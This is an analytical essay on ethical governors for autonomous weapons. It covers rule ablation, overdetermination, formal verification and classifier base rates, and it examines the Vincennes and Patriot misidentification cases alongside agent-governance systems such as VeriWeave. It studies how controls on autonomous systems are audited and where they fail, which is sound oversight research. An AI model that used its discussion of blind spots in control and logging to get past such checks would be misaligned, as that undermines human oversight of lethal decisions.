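Suppose 30 villagers were standing 500 feet from the fighters. A GBU-12 would have to land within 1,000 feet of the fighters to hit them, so it would land within 1,500 feet of the villagers, who would be inside its 2,000-foot radius for noncombatants. The governor would reject the bomb if it counted 30 casualties as more than low damage. A Hellfire would be safer for the villagers, but its radius for combatants is only 10 feet, too small to destroy a large group standing in rows. The chain gun's radius is smaller still. The search would return "Failure", and the drone would hold fire even with the cultural-property rule switched off. This is only an illustration, because the published figures are for attacks on convoys. The original suppression message would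 have been the same with or without the villagers.

The investigator also has to switch off the rule everywhere it applies, because the weapon search tests the prohibitions again. If the investigator skipped only the interpreter's test, the search would still find that the fighters were close to the cemetery, wherever the drone released its weapon. It would return "Failure", and the investigator might conclude that the rule made no difference when it was the only obstacle.

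Another approach is to change the facts and keep the rule. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, did this for office assistants by matching test cases that broke a policy with safe cases that used the same kind of action on a permitted person or document. For the drone, the safe version would be the same gathering with the cemetery removed from the map. If the drone held fire in the original and attacked in the safe version, the cemetery made the difference, but possibly through another rule that uses the same assertion. Switching off the cultural-property rule as well would show whether that rule was responsible.

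A governor could run some of these tests itself and store the results. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), a system that checks the actions of business software agents, can attach a record to each decision of what would have changed it. It does this by running the same decision procedure on an altered case. In the paper's example, the system allowed an action, but would have sent it to a human reviewer if the supporting evidence had been missing, and would have denied it if it had sent secret data outside the organisation. An ethical governor could add a similar line to each suppression, such as "with this rule off: fire". It would have to finish the tests it normally skips, including the weapon search, but it could do this after blocking the attack, when there is less hurry.

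### When two rules block the same attack

Rerunning a case with one rule off can also be misleading. Suppose the cemetery is just outside the mission boundaries and the boundary rule now has the correct formula, so both prohibitions apply. The drone has orders to attack gatherings, and a proportionate attack is available.

| Cultural-property rule | Boundary rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Suppression |
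| Off | On | Suppression |
| On | Off | Suppression |
| Off | Off | Fire |

If either rule alone is switched off, the other still stops the attack. If an investigator counted a rule as a cause only when removing it changed the outcome, neither rule would count, even though nothing else stopped the attack. Philosophers call cases like this overdetermination. Their usual example is two fires that merge before they reach a house, each large enough to burn it down alone.

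A better test is to switch off the other obstacles to the attack first and then see whether the rule makes a difference. With the boundary rule off, the drone holds fire if the cultural-property rule is on and attacks if it is off, so the cultural-property rule is a cause. By the same test, the boundary rule is also a cause. The hospital rule is not, because it does not apply in this case and switching it on or off makes no difference, whichever other rules are on.

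Testing every combination of ten rules would take 1,024 runs, but the governor's design makes this unnecessary because no other rule can cancel a true prohibition. Let K be the complete list of obstacles in a case: inadequate discrimination, each true prohibition, the lack of a true obligation, and the lack of a proportionate attack. Each obstacle in K blocks the attack by itself, so an obstacle is decisive only if it is the only one in K.

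A single run would produce the whole list if it continued through every test after the first failure. The investigator should run the weapon search with the true prohibitions turned off to see whether civilian harm alone would have blocked the attack. The log for this example could then read: "Enough to block: cultural-property rule, boundary rule. Decisive alone: none."

If the interpreter stopped at the first true prohibition, the log would list only that one. A commander who read only about the cemetery might order the drone to wait until the fighters left it. The drone would then propose the attack again, and the governor would block it again, this time because of the boundary. A log that listed every true prohibition would have prevented the pointless wait.

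The hidden rule could also look useless. If the governor always tested the cultural-property rule first, the boundary rule would never appear in the log for attacks that broke both. Someone reviewing a year of suppressions might decide that the boundary rule did nothing and switch it off. If another reviewer later removed the cultural-property rule, nothing would stop attacks that broke both rules.

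Other systems avoid this by testing every rule. Wu and Gong's checker simulates the result of an action, checks it against seven conditions, and bases its verdict on the most serious violation. VeriWeave records every rule that applies, even when a ban overrides a rule that calls only for human review. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that if the first matching rule decided the outcome, reordering the policy file could change the decision. In the Georgia Tech design, reordering the prohibitions could change the reason the governor reports, but not its decision.

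### What published ablations have found

There appears to be no published ablation of a weapon governor's rules. The closest recent work is *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark that scored an autonomous agent on simulated military missions. It used 215 configurations with 12 levels of ethical difficulty, and scored abilities such as recognising civilian bystanders and not marking targets near them. These scores can show that an agent held back, but not which rule, if any, made it do so.

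VeriWeave provides a fuller example from outside the military. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues generated 60,000 artificial requests from fields such as healthcare and finance, each with a correct answer. They then removed one control at a time:

| Control removed | Decided correctly | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.88% | 0% |
| Check that the required evidence is present and acceptable | 71.27% | 28.73% |
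| Priority of bans over other rules | 76.75% | 21.15% |
| Human review of unfamiliar actions | 86.04% | 12.84% |
| Human review of high-impact actions | 89.98% | 8.90% |
| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 91.55% | 6.65% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 98.80% | 0.08% |

The evidence check decided many of these cases. But the percentages depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers generated, and the researchers wrote the correct answers to match the principles the system enforces. The results show that the parts work as intended, but they don't show how often each part would matter in a real organisation.

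The last row could mean that the check for contradictory evidence is almost useless, or that other controls catch most of the same cases, as the boundary rule did at the cemetery. Removing one control at a time does not show which explanation is correct, so the researchers would also have to remove controls in pairs, which would take 15 more tests for six controls.

A decisive control can also be wrong. In a separate test of 150 cases, two people independently judged that VeriWeave should allow 80 of the actions, but it sent 30 of those 80 for human review. Removing a control in those 30 cases might have improved its agreement with human judgment.

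Ablations are harder to interpret when a learned model takes part in the decision. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) tested a financial decision system by disabling each of four controls in turn, with 300 cases per condition. Without the quality checks on the model's reasons, one error measure rose from 0.074 to 0.109, as the researchers predicted. They also predicted that another measure would get worse if the agent generated its own list of options, but it improved slightly, from 0.260 to 0.237. If that measure is a share of cases, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

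The rule layer of the Georgia Tech governor always produces the same verdict from the same inputs, so one rerun is enough to show whether a rule was decisive in a particular case. Finding out how often the rule matters would still require many cases.

### What formal verification adds

Formal verification uses mathematics to check a claim about a program for every possible case in a defined model. Dennis and colleagues applied one such method, model checking, to a rewritten version of the Bristol consequence engine. In model checking, software works through all the ways a program could run.

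The engine had to choose among four unspecified actions. Each could have any combination of four outcomes: a human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, a human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four. The model checker covered all of them and proved this property, where "selected" means that the engine judges the action acceptable and "falls" means that it predicts a human will fall:

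**selected(a₁) ∧ falls(a₁) → falls(a₂) ∧ falls(a₃) ∧ falls(a₄)**

The engine selects an action that it predicts will drop a human into the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. Another proof, on the robot's own safety, showed that the engine selects an action that would drop the robot into the hole only if each alternative would either do the same or make a human fall or collide.

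Ablation cannot provide this kind of assurance, because it tests only the cases someone chooses to run. If a verified engine's log showed that the robot had chosen an action predicted to harm someone, an investigator would know that every alternative it evaluated was also predicted to cause harm. But the proof covers only the rewritten version, not the weighted scores that the physical robots used.

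Dennis and Fisher report a similar proof for ETHAN, a program that ranks plans for unmanned aircraft by the ethical principles they would break. Model checking showed that ETHAN chooses a plan that breaks a principle only if every other available plan is worse.

These proofs show that a program chooses correctly given its inputs, not that the inputs are right or that the result will be good. Dennis and colleagues also put their engine in a simulated grid of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk towards it. They proved that neither person fell in if the robot believed that person was in danger and could reach them safely. One of the two still had about a 72% chance of falling in, because the hole was between that person and the robot.

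The Georgia Tech governor's rules should be simple enough to verify in the same way. Twenty true-or-false assertions have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, which a computer can check quickly. A proof could establish that the governor never permits an attack while an active prohibition is true.

Formal analysis can also find conditions that are never decisive. Let D mean that the target is discriminated and L that it is close to a cultural landmark. The governor requires D before it tests the cultural-property rule, whose formula is D ∧ L. An attack that passes both tests must therefore satisfy:

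**D ∧ ¬(D ∧ L) = D ∧ ¬L**

Deleting D from the rule would not change any verdict, as long as both tests use the same judgment about the target. If a log listed both conditions as reasons for the suppression at the cemetery, only the landmark condition could have affected the outcome.

A proof that the governor follows its formulas would not reveal the missing NOT in the boundary rule, because the governor would be following the faulty formula correctly. To find the error, someone who knows the rules of engagement would have to write a separate requirement, such as "never permit an attack outside a kill zone", without copying it from the code. The model checker would then find a combination of assertions for which the governor permits such an attack.

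## Are the important decisions made before the governor runs?

Formal verification can prove that a governor applies its rules correctly to the assertions it receives. Critics of the design object that this is the easy part. The rules operate on assertions such as "target is discriminated", so the person or program that sets them decides most of the hard cases. That person or program has already classified the people on the ground as fighters before the governor tests a prohibition, and the log records the classification as a fact.

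In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) uses Arkin's governor to illustrate that coded rules can apply only after something has classified the people and objects involved, case by case and in context. The laws of war separate soldiers from civilians, but they also protect captured soldiers and allow attacks on civilians who take part in the fighting. If the fighters wear no uniforms, a machine has to work out who belongs to which group before it can apply any rule.

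Arkin's group called accurate discrimination in the fog of war "a major assumption of this research" and said it believed such discrimination would ultimately be possible.

### The score and the threshold

In the full design, the robot's perception system gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty score, λ. Each class has a threshold, τ, which people set before the mission. In simplified form, the assertion is:

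**TargetDiscriminated = (class is combatant) ∧ (λ ≥ τ)**

The governor therefore does some checking of its own. If the score falls short, the robot can try to raise it, for example by flying closer. But the governor cannot check whether the score was right. The design allows outside intelligence to change the score, but Arkin's group had not yet chosen a method for this and wrote only that it would probably be probabilistic. The group published an algorithm for the tests that follow, but not for the step that matters most to the objection.

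An error at this step can affect several later ones. Suppose the system mistakes a group of farmers in a field for soldiers. The group passes the discrimination test, and it may also count as a muster, so an order to attack musters would apply to it. The prohibitions may not prevent an attack either, because there is no cemetery in the field and the cultural-property rule relies on the same assertion about the target.

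### A crowd of 1,000 people

A hypothetical example shows how large the problem can be. A drone examines 1,000 people, 50 of whom are combatants. Its classifier flags 95% of the combatants, a rate known as its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. On average, it flags:

- 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 combatants
- 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 civilians

About 95 people are flagged, and half of them are civilians. The classifier is right about 95% of each group, but there are 19 civilians for every combatant, so a small error rate among civilians produces as many flags as a high success rate among combatants. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the share of combatants in the crowd, the chance that a flagged person is a combatant is:

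**s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]**

Each of the 95 could produce the same entry in the governor's log, showing that the target was discriminated, no prohibition was true, and one obligation was true. Each entry would accurately record what the governor did.

Adding the certainty score to the log might not reveal the problem. Suppose the developers calibrated the classifier on images in which half the people were combatants. With b at 0.5, the formula gives 0.95, so the system might report 95% certainty for each flagged person and pass a threshold of 90%. In the crowd of 1,000, the real probability that a flagged person is a combatant is 50%. To interpret the score, an investigator would need to know how common combatants were in the calibration data and in the area of the attack.

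The threshold also changes the result. The error rates in this table are again hypothetical:

| Threshold | Share of combatants flagged | Share of civilians flagged | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 20% | 49.5 | 190 | 79% |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| High | 80% | 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 19% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.1% | 25 | 0.95 | 4% |

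Moving from the medium to the high threshold spares 38 civilians and lets seven or eight more combatants go, but the assertion in the log is the same in every row. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many civilians to put at risk for each combatant before the drone has seen anyone.

### Holding fire, and asking for a second opinion

Arkin first replies that a robot can wait, because it doesn't need to protect itself and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary. It can therefore use a higher threshold than a soldier who may die if he hesitates. This advantage could prevent many of the errors in the table's upper rows.

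A confidence threshold protects civilians only if the classifier gives low scores when it is wrong. Civilians who pass a very high threshold are the ones the system has most confidently misidentified, so the threshold does not protect them. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) raises a similar difficulty for robots that would ask a human for help with hard ethical questions. He argues that if people can't trust a machine's judgments, they can't trust it to identify which of those judgments are unreliable.

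Waiting also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake, because the governor repeats its tests in every cycle. If each look at a civilian carried an independent 5% risk of a false flag, the risk of at least one in ten looks would be:

**1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%**

The real figure would probably be lower, because a person who looks harmless in one frame usually looks harmless in the next. Even so, a log that kept only the look that passed could omit nine earlier looks in which the system classified the same person as a civilian.

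Arkin's second reply is that robots can draw on more sources of information than a soldier can. In the crowd example, if a second source had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both sources would flag about 45 combatants and only 2 or 3 civilians. Civilians would then make up 5% of the people flagged, down from 50% with one source.

The improvement depends on the two sources being independent. If the second is an analyst's report based on the same video as the first, it may repeat the first source's mistakes, and the share of civilians could stay close to 50%. Nobody could notice this problem unless the log recorded where each piece of intelligence came from.

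### Choosing an easier place to fight

Another reply is to use autonomous weapons only where there are few civilians to misidentify. Sparrow supports a ban on other grounds but accepts much of this argument. He gives anti-submarine warfare, air-to-air combat and attacks on enemy artillery as examples. Tanks, and to a lesser extent warships, also tend to have distinctive shapes and radar and infrared signatures. He considers existing systems reliable at telling military from civilian equipment in such settings.

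Suppose the classifier used on the crowd examined 50 warships and 10 merchant ships instead. On average, it would flag 47.5 warships and 0.5 merchant ships, so only about 1% of its flags would be wrong. This share is lower because civilian objects make up a much smaller part of what the classifier examines, even though its accuracy is unchanged. Telling the ships apart would probably also be easier, which would reduce the errors further.

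This is a good answer to the base-rate problem, but Sparrow notes that it does little to solve another, which is recognizing when a target is out of the fight. A ship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew working to keep it afloat, may still look like a working warship on radar. The same problem arises with soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, whom attackers must spare. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* includes them in its test of whether a weapon can tell legitimate from illegitimate targets.

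The results in the crowd would also be worse if 5 of the 50 combatants were badly wounded. If the classifier flagged them at the usual rate, its developers would count those flags as successes, but about 55% of the people it flagged would be unlawful targets, instead of 50%.

Restricting the setting also limits where the weapon is useful. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) points out that the boundaries of combat zones are becoming more fluid and contested. A zone that held only soldiers when a commander drew it on the map may contain refugees by the time the drone arrives. The log would need to record the zone's boundaries, the evidence that civilians were absent and the time of the last check.

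### Recognising a rifle is not enough

Critics often combine two claims that need different answers. One is that machines cannot yet recognise people and objects well enough. The other is that whether someone is a lawful target depends on context and intention, which no sensor label captures.

In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) lists robots' inability to tell combatants from noncombatants among the most serious ethical concerns about them. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, concluded that fully autonomous weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards". Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) quote and dispute this conclusion in *Out of the Loop*. Sparrow writes that a drone hunting armed men would have to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, in changing light and from many angles, while both the drone and the scene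 were moving.

This part of the objection is the most likely to become outdated. Arkin lists through-wall radar and acoustic and seismic sensors among the technologies that could give robots better information than soldiers have. Spiegel noted in 2024 that AI systems already classify better than most experts in some areas of medicine, such as radiology. But doctors can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy or the later course of the illness. It is much harder to establish afterwards whether a dead man with a rifle was a fighter, so developers have less reliable data to train and test on.

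Even a system that recognized every object perfectly would still need context to judge what is a legitimate target. Sparrow observes that in many places where wars are being fought, men carry weapons as a matter of honour. An old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on, and foreign troops may be peacekeepers. If a drone correctly identifies a farmer's rifle, a sharper image would not show whether he is taking part in the war.

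Suchman argues that no existing definition of a civilian, including the legal one, could be turned into a recognition algorithm. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Software that recognises faces or gaits needs either a database of known people or a general profile of a fighter, and profiles are prone to false positives.

Her argument also casts doubt on the crowd example's arithmetic, which assumed that everyone agreed on which 50 people were combatants. Somebody has to label the images used to train and test a classifier. If the labellers treated every man with a rifle as a combatant, the farmer would count as a correct detection, and "95% accurate" would mean only that the software agreed with the labellers 95% of the time. The labellers would then have made the important decision about the farmer before the mission,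 possibly years before. Human Rights Watch warns in a later report that developers' biases, including in their choice of training data, could influence a weapon's decisions.

Soldiers cannot see intentions. They infer them from what people do, where they do it and what others report. Drone footage of a man joining an ambush is likewise good evidence of his intentions, so it goes too far to claim that sensors can never reveal someone's status. Suchman's case is better understood as one about rules. She argues that no set of conditions written in advance can cover everything that might matter in combat, especially when opponents work hard to defeat assumptions about how they will behave. Sparrow doubts that a computer could make such judgments without human-level general intelligence. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, identifies a related difficulty, which is that following the rules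 means dealing with words whose meaning varies.

Arkin's point about patience is more useful here than his point about sensors. A robot that doesn't need to defend itself could hold fire until the man with the rifle shot at someone. His conduct would then provide much of the context missing from the image. Waiting might suit a ground robot at a checkpoint, but it would be of little use to a drone ordered to attack a gathering of soldiers who weren't fighting. It could also get friendly troops or nearby civilians killed.

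### How accurate is accurate enough?

Arkin compares robots with human soldiers rather than with a perfect standard. In the survey of American soldiers and Marines he relies on, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Someone who acted on that view would not try to distinguish combatants from noncombatants.

Sparrow replies that Arkin's comparison may be entirely the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse it by saying that others typically killed three. He thinks the comparison makes sense only to someone who cares solely about the total number of civilian deaths.

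Sparrow's example is convincing about deliberate and negligent killing, but it less clearly applies to honest mistakes, which soldiers make even when they take proper care. A fair comparison with human error rates would be relevant to those mistakes. The survey measured attitudes and reported conduct, not how often soldiers misidentified people, so it does not provide one. Soldiers and machines would need to judge the same scenes with the same information, and each scene would need a reliable correct answer.

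Some critics would object even if the machine outperformed humans. Asaro's *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* finds an implicit requirement for human judgment in the laws of war, including the principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. A post on a University of Oxford politics blog argues that an ethical governor has no judgment of any kind, so its actions could match the law without having any ethical or legal significance. Both objections concern who or what makes the decision, so neither more accurate perception nor a fuller log would answer them.

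### The civilian count has the same weakness

The search for a proportionate attack does not offer a second chance to catch a misidentification. It estimates how many civilians an attack would harm, and the system has to identify civilians before it can count them. Suchman makes the more general point that judgments of proportionality presuppose that someone has already applied the principle of distinction.

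Suppose ten fighters and ten villagers are standing around a lorry, and the drone mistakes four of the villagers for fighters. If a bomb would kill everyone there, the results would be:

| | Fighters killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| What the system expects | 14 | 6 |
| What would happen | 10 | 10 |

The mistake lowers the estimate of civilian harm and could also make the target look more valuable, so the proportionality test is easier to pass when discrimination has failed in this way. If the limit were eight civilian deaths, the governor would permit an attack that it would have suppressed with the correct count.

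The military advantage on the other side of the comparison is also an estimate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reproduces the protocol's text, under which civilian harm is weighed against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Sparrow writes that this advantage can depend on, among other things, other ways of achieving the same aim, the consequences of not attacking and the chance of another opportunity. The Georgia Tech prototype reduces all of this to the target's necessity level. In the convoy run, Arkin's group set that level for the whole mission area, not for that convoy. The log could record the level correctly without including any of the reasons for it.

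Narrow settings help with this problem too. Sparrow suggests that in a naval battle far from civilians, it might be possible to guarantee that destroying any military object present would be justified. Commanders would then have judged proportionality in advance for the whole area. That is reasonable if the area really is free of civilians, but the governor's calculation would add little to their decision.

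### Recognising only what is protected

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a simpler weapon that does not have to recognise combatants. People would choose the target through the normal military process. The weapon would look only for things it must not attack, such as a Red Cross symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender. If it unexpectedly detected one in the area of the attack, it would disobey the order and switch to a fail-safe.

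They call this "minimally-just" AI. They contrast it with "maximally-just" AI, which tries to reason about everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality and the rules of engagement, and they describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of that approach. They expect the greater complexity of maximally-just AI to create more opportunities for fatal errors.

The minimal design fails more safely. If the weapon detects a red cross that isn't there, it misses an opportunity to attack. If it fails to detect a real one, the result is the same as with an ordinary weapon, unless the people choosing targets have become less careful because they expect the weapon to correct their mistakes.

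Its log would also be easier to check. A reviewer can usually see whether a stored image contains a red cross, but may not be able to tell from an image of a man with a rifle whether he was a combatant. Galliott and Scholz want the weapon to generate a log for accountability and later review.

But the design protects only people and places that the weapon can recognise as protected, and most civilians carry no symbol. It returns the hardest judgment to humans without making it easier. In the convoy scenario, the weapon might have aborted an attack that threatened the hospital, but it would not have recognised the taxi as protected. If people had used the classifier from the crowd example to draw up the target list, the weapon would have stopped few of the attacks on the 47 or so civilians.

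A system still needs context to recognize some of the protected categories. Galliott and Scholz include people who are out of the fight, and they acknowledge that their constraints vary in difficulty. A white flag may be easy to detect, but in Sparrow's example an unconscious soldier may look just like one lying in ambush, and telling them apart is as hard for a minimal system as for Arkin's.

An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is a war crime, and that the weapon reacts only to protected objects that its operators did not expect. If the operators knew about the false cross, they could still order the attack. The log would then have to record why they believed the cross was false, because otherwise they could use this exception to dismiss a real cross.

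Deliberate tampering with images is harder to assess. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, researchers altered stop signs so that the changes looked like ordinary wear, and a classifier mistook every one for a speed-limit sign. A second team found that systems that locate a sign in the scene before classifying it made no errors on the same signs. The first team had cropped the images by hand, so its result may be weak evidence of how a weapon would perform as it approaches a real building.

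### Does it matter that people decide earlier?

The objection is largely right when someone's identity is in doubt, because the hard judgments are then made before the governor runs. It applies less to the cemetery scenario, where nobody doubted that the men were enemy fighters and the question was whether the law allowed an attack on them there. A coded rule can help answer that kind of question.

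Nobody seems to have measured which kind of case is more common. The opening chapter of Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), written with John Canning, states that the ability to tell lawful from unlawful targets drives most ethical concerns about armed robots. This claim is evidence of what worries people, but it doesn't measure how often a target's identity decides a case.

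Decisions made before the governor runs can be sound. Schmitt and Thurnher, two military lawyers, point out that even a fully autonomous weapon involves humans, because someone has to program its parameters and an operator has to decide to use it in a particular place. They argue that existing law already governs those choices and that a complete ban would be premature. Their case rested partly on the claim that no such weapon had passed the design stage, which may no longer be true.

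Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) stresses that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know precisely whom or what it will strike, because sensor processing determines the specific target and the exact time and place of the attack.

Both descriptions can be true of the same weapon, and the setting determines how much the operator's ignorance matters. A commander who sends the weapon into a stretch of sea containing 50 warships and 10 merchant ships already knows that any vessel it finds is probably a warship. Over the crowd of 1,000, the commander knows only that any given person is 95% likely to be a civilian, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the classifier.

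The law can treat the two missions differently. The protocol prohibits attacks with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". A commander who knew that half the people flagged in the crowd would be civilians would struggle to show that the weapon met this standard there, but might be able to show it at sea. Wood (2025) similarly argues that distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

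### What the raw data would add

A log could record much more than the assertion. Some additions would settle questions of fact, but each has a limit:

| Addition to the log | What an investigator could find out | What could remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Images and other sensor data | Whether the "rifle" was an umbrella | Why a man was carrying a real rifle |
| Certainty score and threshold | Whether the target only just passed, and whether someone had lowered the threshold | Whether the score was accurate for that place |
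| Version of the classifier and the instructions given to its labellers | Whether a rerun gives the same score, and whether labellers treated every armed man as a combatant | Why the classifier gave that score to that image |
| Source and time of each piece of intelligence | Whether two sources were independent, and whether the information was old | Whether the original source was right |
| Earlier looks at the same person | Whether the classification kept changing | Which classification was correct |

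These records would be most useful for finding recognition errors. They would help less with questions of context, because the sensors may never have captured the decisive fact. Spiegel also warns that people increasingly struggle to understand how deep-learning software reaches a classification. An investigator could have the image, the score and the exact software and still not know why the classifier labeled a farmer a fighter. For such cases, the log would need to record why a human believed the person was taking part in the fighting, if any human had considered the question.

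Scores are more useful when investigators can compare many of them with what they learn on the ground. If a classifier's 95% certainty scores are accurate, about 1 in 20 of the people it flags at that level should be civilians. If investigators established the identities of 20 of them chosen at random and found 10 civilians, chance would be an extremely unlikely explanation. They could conclude that the scores were wrong for that area, even without understanding how the classifier worked.

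The governor's log would still omit about 905 people in the crowd, because the controller proposes attacks only on those the classifier has flagged. Investigators could use the 95 entries to find out what share of the flagged people were civilians, but not what share of all civilians the classifier flagged, or how many combatants it missed. For that, the perception system would have to keep its own record of everyone it examined, including those it did not flag.

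## What do records from weapons in use show about misidentification?

Some weapons record what their sensors detect, and investigators have used these records to explain mistaken attacks. None of the systems in the cases below had an ethical governor, but the cases help show whether a log of the rules would have exposed the error and, if not, which other record did or could have.

These cases became public because something went wrong. Armed forces rarely publish records of correctly identified aircraft or people, so the cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

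### The airliner that the crew took for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the captain fired two missiles at the airliner, which his crew had told him was an F-14 fighter.

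The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and recorded their positions, speeds and transponder replies on tape. A transponder answers a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while any aircraft can use Mode III. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, where analysts compared them with the crew's accounts. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out the differences:

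| | What the crew reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s | Only Mode III, code 6760, which the airport had assigned to the flight |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet at missile launch, after a continuous climb |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots at missile launch |
| Route | Veering towards another American ship | Inside its assigned air corridor, between 3 and 4 nautical miles from the centre line |

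The crew had read the altitude correctly at first. Their radio warnings to the aircraft put it at 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which matched the tapes. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting that it was descending. The captain's adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him.

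Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, considered several explanations. The sailor might have confused range with altitude, or stress might have led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, which is the "scenario fulfilment" that Arkin cites. The tapes could not show which explanation was right, because they recorded the system's data about the aircraft but not what the sailor noticed on his screen.

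The records did explain another crew member's memory. The air control supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and Fogarty concluded that the airliner was at this altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

The false transponder reading probably came from a setting on a console. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner, but the device for querying transponders did not follow it automatically. For almost 90 seconds, the device stayed set to the area near the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Investigators never confirmed the source, but they found a plausible explanation in the recorded console actions that they could not have found from the airliner's track alone.

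A log of the rules would probably not have exposed either error. Fogarty found that the captain had applied the correct rules of engagement, given the information he had. If a governor had accepted the crew's reports as evidence assertions, its log could have recorded a hostile aircraft, several unanswered warnings and a valid permission to fire. Comparing the altitude and transponder data with what people had reported exposed the errors.

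### Did the false reports decide the attack?

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that calling the aircraft an F-14 affected the captain's decision. The crew had first labeled it "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe argued that the captain would have had to treat it the same way under that label, because it was approaching from an airfield with fighters and had not answered the warnings. He also thought that correcting the altitude was unlikely to have changed the decision.

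Investigators could not rerun the captain's decision without the report of a descent, as they could rerun a governor with one assertion changed. The nearest comparison is the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, whose captain judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. He considered its course relative to his ship, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and past experience. His judgment suggests that the evidence could be read differently, but the *Sides* was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

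Analysts also could not determine what the captain and his two main advisers had done at their consoles, because they could not extract data from the display system. The large screens at the front of the room could not display altitude in real time. A future investigator would need to know which data were on each decision-maker's screen, as well as which data the system held.

Records of earlier encounters could also mislead. In the month before the attack, American ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Airliners were more common there than these challenges suggest. One air traffic control centre in the region handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July.

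The tapes also showed errors in the Pentagon's first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had initially said the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims.

### The aircraft that a computer took for missiles

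During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews operating Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on 22 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the USS *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004).

According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons. In the Tornado case, the icon indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying directly towards the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder, got no answer and fired in self-defence.

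The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the error to several causes. The computer identified missiles partly by their flight profile and the lack of a transponder reply. Its criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The crew operating the system had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, adds that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

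The *Vincennes* crew acted on false reports even though the ship's computer had the aircraft's correct altitude and transponder code. The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a false identification from their computer, as they had been trained to do.

The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles. A log of how those rules were applied would therefore have recorded an incoming missile, no reply identifying it as friendly, and lawful self-defence. The log could have helped investigators criticise the rules, which the inquiry considered too weak to protect friendly aircraft. To find out why the computer had mistaken an aircraft for a missile, they would also have needed the classification criteria and the flight data that met them.

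A missing transponder reply is especially easy to misread. Patriot could query the Tornado in Mode 4, an encrypted military mode, but the aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without alerting the crew. Patriot could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, because the battery did not have the codes loaded. It is unclear whether Mode 1 would have worked, given the probable power failure, but the inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

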